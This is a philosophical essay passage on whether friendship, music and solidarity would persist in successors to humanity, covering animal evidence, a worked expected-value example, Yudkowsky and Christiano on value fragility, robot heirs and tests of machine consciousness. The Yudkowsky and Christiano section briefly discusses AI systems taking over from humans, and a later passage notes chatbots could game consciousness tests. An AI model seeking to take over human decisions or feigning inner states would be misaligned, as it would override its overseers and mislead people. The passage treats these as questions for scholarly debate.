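If intelligence usually came from social life, intelligent successors would nearly always be social. The evidence is mixed. A recent meta-analysis cited by Basava and colleagues found a positive relationship between sociality and cognition, but most of its studies were of mammals and birds. Some other comparisons, including those of African mole-rats and non-avian reptiles, found larger brains in solitary species.

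To form friendships, animals need to live in groups, recognise individuals and meet them often, as baboons and vampire bats do. Group living alone wouldn't be enough. Herring swim in enormous shoals, but so far as anyone knows, they don't prefer one herring to another.

Music is harder to predict, because scientists disagree about why humans have it. In 2021, Patrick Savage and colleagues proposed that music evolved because it bonds people. Samuel Mehr and colleagues proposed instead that lullabies show infants that a parent is paying attention to them, and that group performances show outsiders how well a group works together. On either theory, a species with helpless young or close-knit groups would have some reason to sing. But that reason is evidently not enough, since chimpanzee mothers carry their infants for years without singing them to sleep.

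| Condition | What it might favour | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Living with the same individuals for years | Friendship | Fairly good for lasting bonds, but weaker for concern for the other's sake |
| Long parental care | Lasting attachments, and perhaps lullabies | Suggestive, and mostly from mammals and birds |
| Cumulative culture | Musical traditions, and causes that strangers can share | Good for humans, with hardly any other species to compare |
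| Conflict between groups | Loyalty within a group | Plausible, but it may also make solidarity with outsiders less likely |

The last row matters most for solidarity. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Powell and the philosopher Allen Buchanan start from the standard account of how human morality evolved, in which competition between groups helped make people generous within their own group and hostile to outsiders. Powell told Carroll that people can overcome this hostility under the right conditions, including education and enough resources for everyone, but that the gains are fragile. A successor species with a similar past might be loyal within its groups but rarely stop work to support strangers.

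Powell is more optimistic about social rules, because she defines them by what they do. She counts a rule as a social norm if it keeps a highly cooperative group together and if ordinary members enforce it, not just the strongest. By this definition, social insects have norms and chimpanzees mostly don't. In many insect colonies, workers destroy eggs that other workers have laid. She compares this with burial. Ants remove their dead to prevent disease, and she suggests that human burial may have evolved for the same reason, whatever people believe about the afterlife.

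This is a sensible way to study evolution, but it makes it easy to infer too much from evidence of convergence. Creatures that feel nothing for each other might evolve something that serves the function of friendship, such as a reliable exchange of food. Ants remove their dead from the nest, but presumably they don't grieve. Someone who hopes that friendship will outlast humanity is hoping for feelings such as grief as well as the behavior.

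### An example with numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that another intelligent, sentient species has a 30 per cent chance of arising after human extinction, and that if one does, it has a 70 per cent chance of being social. A social species could have any of the three goods, but a solitary one could have only music.

| Good | Chance if the successor is social | Chance if it is solitary | Overall chance |
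|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | 80 per cent | 0 | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 16.8 per cent |
| Music | 60 per cent | 20 per cent | 0.3 × (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 14.4 per cent |
| Solidarity | 50 per cent | 0 | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 10.5 per cent |

If each good is worth 100 when the species that inhabits the future has it, a successor certain to have all three, as in the opening case, would be worth 300. Here the expected value is 16.8 + 14.4 + 10.5 = 41.7, about 14 per cent of that. So someone who would see no loss in the opening case could still think that extinction would probably be a disaster for music and friendship.

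The expected value depends heavily on the first number. With Conway Morris's confidence, that number might be 90 per cent, and the expected value would rise to 125.1. On a view closer to Gould's, it might be 1 per cent, and the expected value would be about 1.4. We can't find the chance of getting all three goods by multiplying their separate chances, because a species whose members care about their friends is probably more likely to care about injustice too.

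Humans might not keep these goods for ever either. Tonn (2007), in *Futures Sustainability*, compares the chance that humans survive with the chance that intelligent life evolves again multiplied by the chance that the new species survives. There would be a case for favouring human extinction only if the second figure were higher, which is impossible if the successors would be no better at surviving than humans. For example, if each species would have a 40 per cent chance of surviving, the two figures would be equal if a successor were certain to evolve. If the chance of one evolving were 30 per cent, the second figure would be 12 per cent.

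### Yudkowsky and Christiano on other minds' values

The example treats each good as something a species either has or lacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, argues in *Value is Fragile* (Read the Sequences) that a small difference in values could ruin nearly everything. He thinks a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that reliably preserve the details of human morality, including people's standards for improving it.

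He imagines three minds in which removing one human value spoils the rest. The first has almost all human values but doesn't dislike repetition, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. The second values the feelings humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when there is no friend. The third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them.

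Yudkowsky expects people to call this provincial. He answers that he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But he thinks wanting such a galaxy is itself a human value, which most possible minds wouldn't share. So there is no reason to expect a wonderfully strange future unless someone with that value has influence over it.

His examples are convincing about the minds he describes, but those minds have enormous power and pursue their goals without limit. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, includes this condition when he defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values lead to importantly different places under *extreme optimization*. The animals in the opening case aren't optimising anything so thoroughly. If they minded repetition a little less than humans do, they might sing the same song for a month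 before getting tired of it. They also need to find food and avoid danger, so an animal that did only one thing would fare badly.

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people want (AI alignment), asked in 2018 when it would be good to hand the future to an AI that didn't share human preferences. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* lists his main points. He treats whether an AI's preferences are good and whether it can suffer as separate questions. He also thinks it is a mistake to compare AI systems to children, who we hope will flourish in their own way. AI systems could equally turn out like powerful corporations that are mostly indifferent to human beings.

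Christiano doesn't think that just any successor would do, but he describes one that might. He imagines people running a simulation of evolution until it produces a civilisation, then considering whether to let that civilisation out to take over from them. Its members would have inherited nothing from human culture. Christiano applies the golden rule and suggests that handing over to them could be reasonable if they were the sort of civilisation that would do the same for others in our position.

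Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that a universe full of paperclips would be worthless and that a universe of happy strangers could be wonderful. They disagree about whether good values have to come from humans. Yudkowsky assumes that a mind that doesn't inherit human values in detail will almost certainly lack something essential. Christiano leaves open the possibility that another civilisation could develop good values independently, because it evolved under similar pressures or learned to treat others fairly.

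The animal evidence gives Christiano some support about successors that evolve, since elephants and bats form attachments without learning to from humans. But his test doesn't cover all three goods, because a civilisation could follow the golden rule perfectly and have no music.

There is less evidence about whether machines would have these goods. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* objects that people too often picture such systems as paperclip makers with random, alien preferences. The objection is fair for systems that learn from an enormous amount of human writing. A piece from the research organisation Forethought argues that people should worry more about which AIs take over the most important decisions than about whether any do. It contrasts AIs that roughly mirror human values with AIs that think carefully about philosophy for themselves. Yudkowsky would presumably ask how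 the second kind acquired their standards for a good philosophical argument.

### Successors that people make

People who built their own successors wouldn't have to wait for evolution. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that if a slow disaster, such as runaway climate change, threatened to kill everyone, people should prepare humanoid robots as heirs. Each robot could imitate a particular person's voice, memories, tastes and affections. Lavazza and Vilaça take the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to replace her sick daughter.

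Shiller assumed that his happier artificial minds would be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think their robots probably wouldn't be, at least not as humans are. They argue that the robots would still preserve part of the value of the human world. The robots could behave morally even without moral motives, and might one day restart life or help new sentient beings to evolve. That last possibility is a good reason to build them. But until then, the robots could preserve *Winterreise* only as an archive does. One robot might give up a vital part to save another, as Klara does for the girl, but if they felt nothing, neither would have suffered or been comforted.

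Researchers disagree about how to tell whether a machine is conscious. In a 2025 paper, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues recommend looking inside AI systems for features that scientific theories connect with consciousness, such as a shared workspace that makes information available to many processes at once. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, also in 2025, argues that consciousness may depend on being alive and not just on computation. If so, a machine could have all of these features without being conscious.

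A machine's statements are even weaker evidence that it is conscious. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a test that asks a machine about ideas such as reincarnation and leaving one's body, on the theory that only a conscious being would easily grasp them. Lavazza and Vilaça think advanced chatbots could pass it and still have no inner life, since human writing is full of these ideas. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem.

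Evidence favours a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a chatbot trained on human conversations would greet a returning user warmly 95 per cent of the time, whether or not it cared about the user. The greeting would not be evidence either way. An animal that had never met a human could not be copying human behaviour. Suppose it would keep visiting a dying companion 50 per cent of the time if it cared and 5 per cent of the time if it didn't. Seeing it do so would multiply the odds that it cared by ten.

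A program can also write a touching lullaby because it has learned how lullabies go, whether or not it enjoys them or has ever wanted anyone to sleep. Schneider and Turner recommended testing machines before they had learned what humans say about consciousness. If a machine developed in similar isolation began singing to itself, that would be much better evidence that it enjoyed the music, but it wouldn't know any human music.
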